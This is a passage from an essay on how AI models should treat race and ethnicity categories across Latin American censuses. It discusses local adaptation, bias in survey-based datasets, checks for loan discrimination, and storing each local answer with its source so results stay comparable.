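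Local adaptation can also mean adopting a government's view. For decades, most Latin American censuses did not count people of African descent, and a model that followed those censuses strictly would have left them out too. Following public opinion has a similar drawback. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for adapting models to different societies, reproduces the values that people express in international surveys. Where respondents say that men have a greater right to jobs than women, it produces text that defends the idea.

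That choice is correct for simulating a survey but not for advising a user. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* makes roughly the right distinction. It supports using local context to interpret a question, but opposes adapting to values that fall below a minimum standard. A model can fill in Mexico's census form as Mexico designed it. If the user then asks how many Mexicans are white, the model should say that the census has no question about this and look for a survey that does.

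Some critics may worry more about hidden discrimination. Suppose a bank uses one model to assess loans in Brazil and Mexico, and the model records race only where the national census has a category for it. The bank could then compare white and parda applicants in Brazil but not white and mestizo applicants in Mexico. Letting people describe themselves causes a milder version of this problem, because those who discriminate go by how a person looks to them, which may not match the person's own description.

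This objection is right about the data but does not justify changing how the bank addresses customers. The bank can use each applicant's own words in conversation. With permission, it can separately collect skin tone or observed race for a sample of applicants and use that data only to check for unequal treatment. It should report results for more than one measure of race, since the size of the wage gap in the Brazilian records depended on how the researchers measured race.

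The case for one global standard is that researchers can't compare countries whose categories differ. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) answers that cultural tasks have no single solution, and that testers should ask whether an answer is appropriate within a given framework. This is mostly persuasive for race, but it goes too far if it means that no answer is wrong, since "Latina" is wrong on a form whose five options don't include it.

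A global list would also make countries look comparable when they are not. If researchers translated every census into white, Black, Indigenous and mixed, Brazil would appear to be 45.3% mixed and Colombia would appear to have no mixed people, because its census does not count mestizos separately. Skin tone is a better common measure for many purposes, although lighting and differences between raters affect it.

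Developers can keep answers comparable across countries by storing each local answer with its source. Researchers can later convert "parda, self-declared, Brazilian census list, 2026" to "mixed" for an international table, but they can't recover Marina's answer if the record contains only "mixed".
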